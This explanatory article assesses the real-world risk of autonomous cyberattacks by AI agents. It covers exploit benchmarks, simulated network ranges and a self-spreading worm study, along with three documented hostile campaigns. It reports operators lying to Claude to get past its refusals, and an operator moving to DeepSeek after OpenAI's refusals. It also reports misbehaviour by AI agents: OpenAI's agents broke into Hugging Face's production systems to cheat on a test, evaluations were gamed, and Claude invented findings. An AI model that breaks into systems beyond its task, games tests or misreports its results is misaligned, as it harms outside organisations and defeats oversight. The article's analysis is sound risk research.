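# Autonomous cyber operations by AI agents: the threat to real-world infrastructure and what incidents do to risk assessments

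## What an autonomous cyber operation is and what a risk assessment asks

An autonomous cyber operation is an intrusion into computer systems in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps without a person directing each one. In 2025 and 2026, such operations reached real organisations. Hackers, some with links to governments, launched several. Others began as safety tests at AI companies, where nobody had meant to attack anyone outside. The subject belongs to both computer security and AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it.

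### Agents and intrusions

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a database or a means of running code. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe the loop in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe: the model writes a plan, picks a tool, uses it, evaluates the result and chooses the next step, sometimes keeping notes in a memory. The agent can take dozens of actions this way without human input. An ordinary attack script also runs without human input, but it applies the same instructions to every target and stops when an instruction fails, whereas an agent reads the error and tries something else. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) focuses on this difference between automation and autonomy, and warns that organisations that mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one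 may cut human oversight just where they need it.

An intrusion goes through stages. The attacker finds a target and looks for a weak point, such as outdated software, a leaked password or, more rarely, a zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to its maker when someone first exploits it. Then the attacker enters. The first machine is seldom the valuable one, so the attacker gains access to other machines and more powerful accounts. Finally, the attacker takes or changes something, for example by copying a customer list or locking files and demanding a ransom.

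The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence the cyberattack chain. One failed step can end the attempt. Suppose an intrusion takes twenty steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time but can't recover from mistakes. It completes the chain about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the chain about 82% of the time. So a modest gain in reliability can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and an agent that can notice and undo its errors does better still. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that autonomous attacks were still limited because agents were unreliable over long sequences. Agents lost track of where they were and couldn't get past simple errors without help.

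### Four levels of autonomy

Researchers grade autonomy in several ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight or control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades autonomy by the user's role and treats it as a design decision that a developer can change without changing the model's ability. For intrusions, four levels based on who decided what are enough. The examples are invented.

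- **Level 1: AI advises a person.** A man wants to get into a dental practice's booking system. He asks a chatbot what an error message means and does everything else himself.
- **Level 2: AI carries out steps a person chose.** He tells an agent to list the practice's machines that face the internet, reads the list, thinks about it, and gives the agent its next task.
- **Level 3: A person sets only the goal.** He tells the agent to get the patient records and goes to bed.
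- **Level 4: Nobody intended the attack at all.** A software firm leaves an agent to repair a failing program overnight. The repair needs a file on a supplier's server. The agent finds a password that someone once posted in public, logs in and fetches the file.

Levels 3 and 4 are autonomous cyber operations. The dental case, at level 3, is hostile use, in which a person or group deliberately sets an AI agent to attack others. The software firm's case, at level 4, is unintended access, in which an AI agent enters a real system that nobody running it meant it to enter. Level 4 takes no more skill than level 3, since the same model could perform the same actions in both. The difference is where the decision to intrude came from. This matters for prevention because a company can ban a hostile customer and the police can arrest him, but there is no attacker to deter at level 4.

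Real cases do not always fit a single level. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes attack software that needs only an objective from its operator. The software plans the steps, carries them out and uses the results to decide what to do next, and it can work on many targets at once. That is level 3, except that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns on record. The share of automated steps does not determine the level either, because a person who makes only three of a thousand decisions may make the most important ones.

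The word "fully" is also ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Otto (2026) reports the claim in the headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. These reports are compatible because a single attack can run without help even if no agent in operation could do everything without oversight.

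### Office systems and operational technology

Nearly every organisation has office systems for email, payroll and customer records. Some also have operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST's glossary entry *operational technology* (2016) gives examples including industrial control systems, building automation and transport.

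An intruder who can read a water company's email does not necessarily control its pumps. Careful operators separate the office network from the one that runs the equipment, so the intruder needs a second way in. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists access controls as a further barrier, along with safety systems that leave the equipment in a harmless state when a fault occurs. The intruder also has to understand the physical process well enough to predict the effect of a change. All this takes time. According to BlueDot Impact, the attackers who cut power in Ukraine prepared inside the network for more than six months before a strike that lasted 30 minutes.

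These barriers are real but uneven. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) quotes specialists who say that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment. Attackers once had to obtain the devices or study the manuals. Some operators leave control equipment directly reachable from the internet, so an attacker doesn't need to go through an office network. An attack on computers can also lead an operator to stop a physical service itself. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, shut its own supply lines after a ransomware attack and paid $4.4 million. Still, news that an agent has entered a utility's office network is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone's water or electricity was in danger.

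### Threat models and the quantities in a risk assessment

A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what general route, to whom, and under which assumptions. For example, a small criminal group might use a rented AI model to enter regional hospitals through outdated software and lock patient records. This threat model assumes that the hospitals are slow to update their software and that the AI model's provider does not notice the attack. Another threat model might involve no criminals, only an AI agent that escapes its sandbox, the closed set of machines in which a developer tests a model's abilities. Evidence for the second threat model may give little support to the first.

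A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harms in a threat model are, given the safeguards. For AI agents and intrusions it depends on four quantities:

- Capability is what a model can do when it tries, with safeguards reduced.
- Propensity is how often a model does a thing in given conditions without being asked to.
- Exposure is how easily an attacker can reach and enter an organisation's systems, and how much then depends on them.
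- Consequence is the harm that follows from a successful intrusion.

A rough formula shows how they combine:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on capability and exposure. Exposure also affects the amount of harm, which varies with what depends on the system. Propensity determines the number of attempts at level 4. In hostile use, the number of attempts depends on how many people want to attack and how much work they can do, and autonomy affects this number independently of skill. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that a shortage of skilled operators often limits cyber operations today. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that one operator can run hundreds or thousands of agents at once.

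In an invented example, five skilled people try to break into 50 organisations a year and succeed at one in ten, so they have five victims. If they instead use agents that try 5,000 organisations and get into one in a hundred, they have 50. The number of victims rises tenfold even though the agents are far worse at intruding than the people were. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, finds something similar in the actual tools, which increase speed and scale but leave attackers' methods and the flaws they target unchanged. Multiplying attempts by success rate gives only a crude estimate. If thousands of organisations share one flaw, they may all be breached in the same week, and if the first victims raise the alarm, later attempts may fail.

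### The argument for a real-world risk

The case for treating all this as more than a laboratory concern can be put as an argument:

1. AI agents can intrude into computer systems.
2. Someone will set them to do so, or they will do so unprompted.
3. Many organisations within their reach have weak defences.
4. The harm from an intrusion can be large.
5. Therefore, intrusions by AI agents are a serious real-world risk.

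Controlled tests and real incidents both provide evidence about whether agents can intrude. Tests can be repeated and used to compare models, but Bengio and colleagues observe that most of them measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack. An incident shows a whole attack, and one case is enough to show that such an attack is possible. When their report appeared in February 2026, nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by an AI system in the real world. By November, Google had reported one, which Otto covers.

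The second premise joins two different claims with an "or", one about hostile use and one about agents attacking unprompted, which makes it easy to accept and easy to misuse. Reports from AI companies, security firms and government agencies provide evidence about hostile use, though they can cover only what somebody detected and chose to publish. The evidence on unprompted attacks, which are a matter of propensity, comes from records of what agents did when nobody asked for an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak offer a reason to expect such attacks. They argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, produces systems indifferent to the means they use. Their argument supports a tendency but doesn't establish how often such attacks happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides at least one instance, in which agents took "dangerous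 actions that no human directed".

Evidence on whether defences are weak comes from surveys, internet scans and records of how fast organisations repair known flaws. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. These figures exclude incidents that respondents didn't notice or chose not to report. They also count attacks together with breaches, so they are a better guide to how often organisations are attacked than to how easily they are breached. Weak defences matter because an agent "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, according to Switzerland's cyber chief, quoted in *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026).

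Evidence of large harm comes mostly from attacks that people carried out. BlueDot Impact cites NotPetya, malicious software that spread through unpatched Windows computers, halted the shipping company Maersk for a week and did more than $10 billion of damage. Recent attacks on infrastructure have done far less damage. Sabin describes the disruption as limited, even where hackers affected the water pressure in some American towns. These cases show how much harm an intrusion can do, but not how often an intrusion by an agent would do that much.

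The four premises also do not guarantee the conclusion, because the organisations with weak defences might be dental practices and parish councils, while those whose failure would hurt many people are well guarded. The argument also needs evidence that agents can enter organisations on which a great deal depends, or a reason to think that many small harms will add up, as they can when thousands of firms share a single flaw. Exposure therefore includes both ease of entry and dependence, and an assessment that measures them on different organisations has not established the risk.

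### Why developers test attack ability with safeguards reduced

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with an attack. They also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. If a developer leaves these safeguards on while testing how well a model can attack, a low score could mean that the model could not do the task, or that it could but refused. Only inability would be reassuring, because refusals can fail. Csernatoni and Pawlak judge that safety training proved inadequate against persistent attempts to persuade a model to comply, and Bengio and colleagues note that bad actors can remove the protections from a model that a developer has published for download.

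So developers measure what a model can do with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) runs its attack evaluations without the classifiers it uses in its public products, to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". The results help the company decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

The practice removes a layer of protection just when the developer is instructing a model to attack things, so safety then depends heavily on containment within the test environment and on monitoring. That containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into production systems (live systems that an organisation and its users depend on) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

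The research group Epoch AI distinguishes the model's ability to carry out the attack in that case from its choice to do so. Earlier tests had given good reason to expect that models with disabled safeguards could carry out such an attack. The separate finding is that the model chose to, merely to cheat on a test. When a developer tells a model to attack in a test, the score is evidence of the model's capability, and may understate it if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The score is not an estimate of how often the same model would attack a stranger's computers unasked.

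## What controlled tests show agents can do

Tests of attack capability differ in how much of an intrusion they cover. Some require an agent to build an attack from a known flaw. Others measure how far an agent gets inside a simulated company before it stalls. Nearly all run with safeguards reduced.

### Turning known flaws into attacks

To do harm with a flaw in a program, someone must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. By April 2026, public tests of this skill had become so easy that Anthropic could find none hard enough for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that many early comparisons used benchmarks on which models scored close to the maximum, which hid how far Mythos Preview was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

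*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) presents a harder benchmark of 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent receives the program, its source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the agent must run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret that it could not otherwise reach. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw. The benchmark covers the middle of an intrusion, since the agent does not have to find the flaw and is not scored on what it could do after exploiting it.

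Each agent had two hours per task and faced targets with their standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the protections on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Still solved, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
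| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary protections stopped most of the exploits, including all of those by the four weakest models. With the protections on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on about 5% of the benchmark's tasks. That share is small, but the flaws came from widely used software, and real attackers have to overcome the same protections.

Other details suggest the main scores understate what the agents could do. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks without levelling off, while Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress in the first half hour. GPT-5.5 also broke in 90 times, and Mythos Preview 69 times, through flaws they had not been assigned. The table excludes these break-ins, though which flaw worked would matter little to an attacker. Some of the assigned flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even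 a perfect agent might score below 100%.

Safeguards also made a large difference. With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. This is reassuring about casual misuse of that product, but it is little evidence of what a determined customer or a model without filters could do.

Scores have risen a good deal since May. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, and 25.95% for GPT-5.5 itself. GPT-5.5 had scored about 13% in the original study, so a model with the same name nearly doubled its score within weeks. This suggests that test conditions matter about as much as the choice of model.

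In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on a revised version of the benchmark, according to noze's release analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the revised version as having 869 tasks and a cap on how much text the model could produce, but no time limit. The rise from 157 tasks to roughly 370 in four months thus reflects both better models and different rules. The revised version also keeps the agent offline. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on the original version when they broke into Hugging Face, according to Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

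### Finding new flaws in real software

Models learn from public text that includes accounts of old flaws and how people exploited them, so they may score well on old flaws partly from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, but OpenAI thinks this result may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and successfully exploited that instead.

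OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, noze reports. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder and OpenAI may have scored the two tests differently. During the newer test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, which it could not have done from memory.

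OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public release. On the operating system, it went from a limited account to full control within 12 hours.

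OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by an outside security company, Irregular, working in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

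That last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser and operating system results. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and OpenAI let a large team of agents work on one product for up to 41 hours. One of the browser exploits that Irregular describes also worked only because the testers had disabled a layer of protection. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra can defeat some well-protected products, given time and source code, but not others, and neither set is evidence that it can break into any system.

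### Crossing a whole network

Cyber ranges are the tests that come closest to a full intrusion. They are simulated networks in which experts have placed a long sequence of weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has two ranges.

The first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

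In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first completions of Cooling Tower, by a newer version of Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 attempts. The same version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The Cooling Tower result is the most direct test result so far for operational technology, because the agent completed an attack on simulated industrial equipment. However, the simulation was small and undefended, and the agent began inside it.

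In July AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best US models reached step 28.5 and completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

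The gap between one and six completions may reflect only a modest difference in reliability per step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 10% chance of finishing would correspond to about 93% reliability per step, and a 60% chance to about 98.4%. With only ten attempts, six completions are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the difference between six and seven completions is not meaningful.

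Open-weight models matter here because their developers cannot monitor their use, ban a user or withdraw a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best of them with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

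AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Under a tight limit on computing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The margin is hard to measure because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

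These scores also measure the intended skill only if agents solve the problem the testers had in mind. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal through an accidental weakness in the test, counting successes overstates the intended skill, although the ability to find such weaknesses may itself be useful to an attacker.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested whether software driven by a small open-weight model could spread by itself (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and gave each machine a common real-world weakness. In 15 seven-day trials without human direction, the software copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

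Guan and colleagues conclude that a self-spreading attacker of this kind is "a present capability". They add that an AI company's refusals and usage limits are irrelevant to it, since the attacker doesn't need any company's service. That is true of any open-weight model, whatever its score. But the claim of a present capability needs qualification, because every machine in the network had a deliberately planted flaw. In a company where a third of the machines had one, the software could have spread to far fewer of them.

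### Planning attacks on industrial systems

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary computers, but *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes the results of a study of industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a set objective.

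Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, the best from outside the US succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

To carry out such a plan, a person or agent would still have to enter the network, confirm that the equipment matched the description, and deal with whatever went wrong. The AISI range is better evidence on those points, although it is only a simulation. Frenos also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. It did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or a refusal to help. Scores varied widely between models, so the results do not support a single claim about what "AI" can do to a power grid.

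Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the setup was fairly simple and that better tools could have improved the models' results.

### Whether the results carry over to real networks

Even if all these numbers are accurate, they may be weak evidence of what agents could do to a real hospital or bank. UK AISI and CAISI list the main reasons themselves. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and its designers built in a route to the goal. The agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and it starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

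The lack of defenders matters most, because an agent on the range can make a mistake, read the error and try again, while in a monitored network the same mistake may end the intrusion. If, for illustration, each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of detection and detection always stopped the attack, an agent that completes the range 60% of the time would succeed only about 12% of the time. The drop would be larger for agents that rely more on trial and error.

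Plenty of real networks also have nobody watching them, so tests without defenders may be realistic for some targets. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. That description may fit a parish council or a small manufacturer, but it fits a large bank less well. Even against a small organisation, a real attacker would first have to gain the access that the model was given.

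The complaint about planted flaws is easier to answer, because FrontierCyber contains none and Astra solved 38% of it. Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, and AISI found and fixed several real issues. People ran that search, and finding an error is easier than using it to get in, but the exercise shows that real systems contain the kind of mistake that test designers plant, even at an organisation that specialises in AI security.

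The evidence that agents can avoid detection is weaker. Irregular uses a separate set of challenges to test how well models evade defences, the skill that matters most against an alert defender. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on these and Astra scored 52%, although average success in multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already survey a network without necessarily setting off alerts, but this is a specialist's judgement, not a measurement.

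But the tests also leave out things that would help an attacker. AISI expects scores on its ranges to keep rising with more computing than its tests allow, and a real attacker has no two-hour limit. An attacker can also try many organisations, so even the illustrative 12% would yield victims. Failed attempts can also do harm in industrial networks, where Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt sensitive equipment.

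On balance, the objection lowers the estimate considerably for well-defended organisations but only slightly for neglected ones. It does not show that agents lack the skill to intrude. Tests could measure how much defenders would reduce the success rate, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges for this reason. But even a perfect range could not measure how many people will set agents to attack, how often an agent will intrude without being asked, or how many real networks have anyone monitoring them.

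## Three hostile campaigns run largely by agents

Investigators have described three campaigns in which people used agents to attack real organisations, in enough detail to separate the agents' work from the operators'. The campaigns took place between September 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic caught its own customers running one of them, and security firms found files that the attackers in the other two had left exposed online. All three investigators have a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic sells the model that the attackers used and the security firms sell protection.

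### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The main source on the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

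The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible.

People chose the targets and built the system that divided each intrusion into small jobs for several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators lied to it about who they were and what the work was for. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weak points, wrote and tested attack code, and sorted the data it had copied. It also kept notes, so the campaign could resume days later without anyone having to work out where it had stopped.

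The operators made decisions at three points. They approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, requests came several times a second, faster than anyone could type them. An ordinary scanning program is just as fast, so speed alone doesn't prove that an agent was making choices. Better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material itself rather than explaining it to a person.

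Two worked examples show how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on it. The operator's share of the working time was therefore between 1% and 14%. But that time included the decision to attack, and if the operator had said no, Claude's hours of surveying would not have led to an intrusion.

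Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic says that the attackers therefore had to check every claimed result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is hard to reconcile with reviews that lasted a few minutes. Either the examples leave out a good deal of checking and so understate the human share of the work, or the reviews were cursory and the operators sometimes acted on false information.

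At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases and picked out proprietary information. Elsewhere it took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic does not say how much the attackers stole in total. It has evidence that they passed their access to other teams after the initial intrusions succeeded, so the damage may have continued beyond what Anthropic could see.

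Some researchers doubted that the campaign should be called "autonomous" because it still required significant human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, an article about a later attack. Anthropic's own description of the approvals supports their objection. Its report is also difficult to check because it names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic could see every request the attackers sent to Claude, so it was well placed to describe what the model did, but outsiders have to take the 80 to 90% figure on trust.

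On the four-level scale, the campaign falls between level 2, where a person chooses the steps, and level 3, where a person sets only the goal. Claude worked alone for hours within each stage, but a person decided whether to start the next one. This was still a large change from the operations Anthropic found in June 2025, in which people directed the work throughout.

### The agent that chose its own targets

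On 7 May 2026, an operator gave an AI agent a task through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the session log and published an analysis on 30 July. According to Unit 42, the operator is a Chinese speaker in the city of Zhuhai who calls himself a security researcher and attacks whatever looks easy. His agent combined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, an open-source program that connects a model to tools.

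The agent began with a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations on the internet, identified one that looked vulnerable, and failed to get in because the owner had not enabled the open access the attack needed. The agent then noted that the number of installations it could exploit was "probably 0" and gave up on the whole product.

The agent then looked for a better target. It compared ten families of products by how many organisations used them, read about recent flaws, and chose a popular program for automating office tasks. A search listed 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent took a sample of about 100 Chinese installations and checked roughly 40, most of which didn't respond. Three were running outdated versions, and the agent tried to exploit them, but this time a login requirement stopped it. The log ends after the agent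 scanned more than 50 others and found no way in.

So the agent chose the product, which of the country's installations to sample and when to give up, decisions that people made in the Claude campaign. The agent failed completely, and all the confirmed victims came from attacks that the operator carried out by hand with conventional tools. He took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He spent several days on a government body in Malaysia, where he took more care to hide. He went after more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack.

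The case became public because the agent made an error. When the operator told it to start a file server, it shared his entire home directory. Anyone who found the server could read his passwords for AI services, his target lists and the agent's logs. "We were able to read through their configuration files," Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew. The exposed files gave Unit 42 better evidence of the agent's decisions than investigators usually get from the victim's side, where an agent and a person running a script can look much the same.

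The log was incomplete, though, and some retellings go beyond it. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by a university security centre in Texas, describes the operator as sending one instruction and walking away. Unit 42 reports only that it could not recover any operator input after the first task. The operator had emptied some directories and deleted at least one list of targets, so later messages may be missing. The agent's notes include its reasons for each change of plan, which makes it unlikely that a person was secretly directing the campaign, but the operator could still have given occasional guidance.

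Unit 42 also overstates a little when it concludes that the session confirms "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". An end-to-end attack would have included entry, movement through a network and theft, and the agent never entered anything. The log confirms only that an agent can find targets, assess them and switch to others without help. Unit 42 also says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but the agent checked the versions of about 40 machines, which a person with an ordinary script could do in an afternoon.

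The claim that the agent only narrowly failed is more plausible. It probed or scanned roughly 90 installations of the second product and could not enter any of them. If those 90 were a fair sample, as many as 3% of all installations could have been open to the attack, or some 800 of the 25,209 in China. An agent that kept going might have found one. But the sample may not have been fair, and machines that didn't respond provide little evidence about the rest. The agent's failure is good evidence that requiring a login stops this attack, but weaker evidence of how many organisations require one.

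The operator had also set up Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after repeated attempts it had disabled an account it believes was his. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed him towards DeepSeek. If so, the safeguards worked on OpenAI's own models, but the attack moved to a competitor's. Unit 42 found signs that he had used OpenAI's programming agent in his attack-development folders, but the chat logs had not survived, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much help he got before the ban.

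The recovered session is a clear example of level 3, but the operator's wider campaign is not, because he himself did the part that produced victims.

### The campaign against Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published a report on an attack by a team of AI agents against an unnamed government in Asia. The Financial Times, which Dream had briefed first, identified the victim as Taiwan. The next day, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. Many later articles merge Dream's account with the ministry's, but the two accounts agree on much less than that suggests.

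Dream says it found an online archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' system had produced. The attackers had built the system from Hermes and OpenClaw, another open-source agent program. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the system attacked in 12 waves over about four days, with up to eight sub-agents working in parallel, each on its own target or method. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* dates the attack to 1–4 July and puts the number of records at 2,564.

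The agents estimated which routes were most likely to work, changed course when one failed, and searched public sources between waves for methods that suited the target systems. They relied on weak passwords and badly configured services, and no zero-day appears in the report. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, adds that Dream warned the affected bodies through national emergency response teams.

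Dream also credits the agents with catching their own mistakes. They discarded seven false findings and accepted a result only after other agents had checked it repeatedly. Before using the stolen accounts to enter more systems, they put the chance of success at 99%, and 84 of the 85 accounts worked. If this is accurate, the attackers had partly solved the problem that slowed the Claude campaign. However, the figures come from the attackers' archive, much of which the agents wrote, and Claude's records in the earlier campaign contained successes that never happened. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot check how far it tested the agents' claims against other evidence.

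The ministry's statement, as Reuters journalists Blanchard and Satter report it, is shorter and more guarded. The ministry says its monitoring units detected an abnormal attack in July, and its National Institute of Cyber Security issued warnings from 20 July. It says the attack came from overseas and the hackers combined manual operations with agents such as OpenClaw. It also says it has established the attack's sources, methods and extent, and that the affected bodies have dealt with it. The ministry did not mention China.

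*資通安全網路月報* (2026), the July issue of the monthly security bulletin from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, adds that the attackers used both OpenClaw and Hermes against government websites, exploited existing weaknesses in some of them, and broke into a cloud service, which led to a data leak. The bulletin counts 145 incident reports from government bodies that month, 62 of them from exercises. The total was 38% lower than a year earlier, so the agents did not cause a surge in reported incidents.

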